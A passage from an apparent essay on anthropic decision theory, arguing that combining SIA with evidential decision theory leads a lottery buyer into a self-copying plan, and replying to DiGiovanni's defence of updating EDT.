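An updating agent can't avoid this loss by committing in advance, as Beauty could, because "buy and copy" is itself a commitment, and EDT with SIA recommends it. Deciding an hour earlier doesn't help either. The agent could then commit to donating, which is worth $10, or plan to make copies of the person she is at that moment, which again seems worth $91.

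In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni suggests that such agents become updateless. This helps only if she becomes updateless before considering the plan. She would then keep her credence of 1% and donate. If both options are open to her, she values becoming updateless at $10 and copying at $91.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends Beauty's bets on the grounds that she no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday. This defence works less well for the buyer, because her evidence for a win exists only if she adopts the plan, whereas Beauty has already woken whatever she decides about the bet. If the buyer refuses the plan, there are no copies, so she is certainly the original, and the draw is still to come, with a 1% chance of success.

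A defender could still accept the plan because, among observers in the buyer's position who adopt it, 91% are right to think that the ticket has won or will win. But the buyer wanted money for the charity, and the accuracy of her copies' beliefs doesn't help the charity.

SIA alone is easier to defend than SIA with EDT. A thirder who follows CDT makes none of the mistakes in the table, though she would still take both boxes from a predictor who uses only statistics. A thirder who follows FDT could keep SIA for her beliefs and choose by the prior. She would then donate the $10 even while agreeing that, if she has adopted the plan, the ticket has probably won. DiGiovanni would resist this, because maximizing expected value by one's updated beliefs is strongly appealing in itself. The thirder who follows FDT would also still have to choose by the prior in Procreation.
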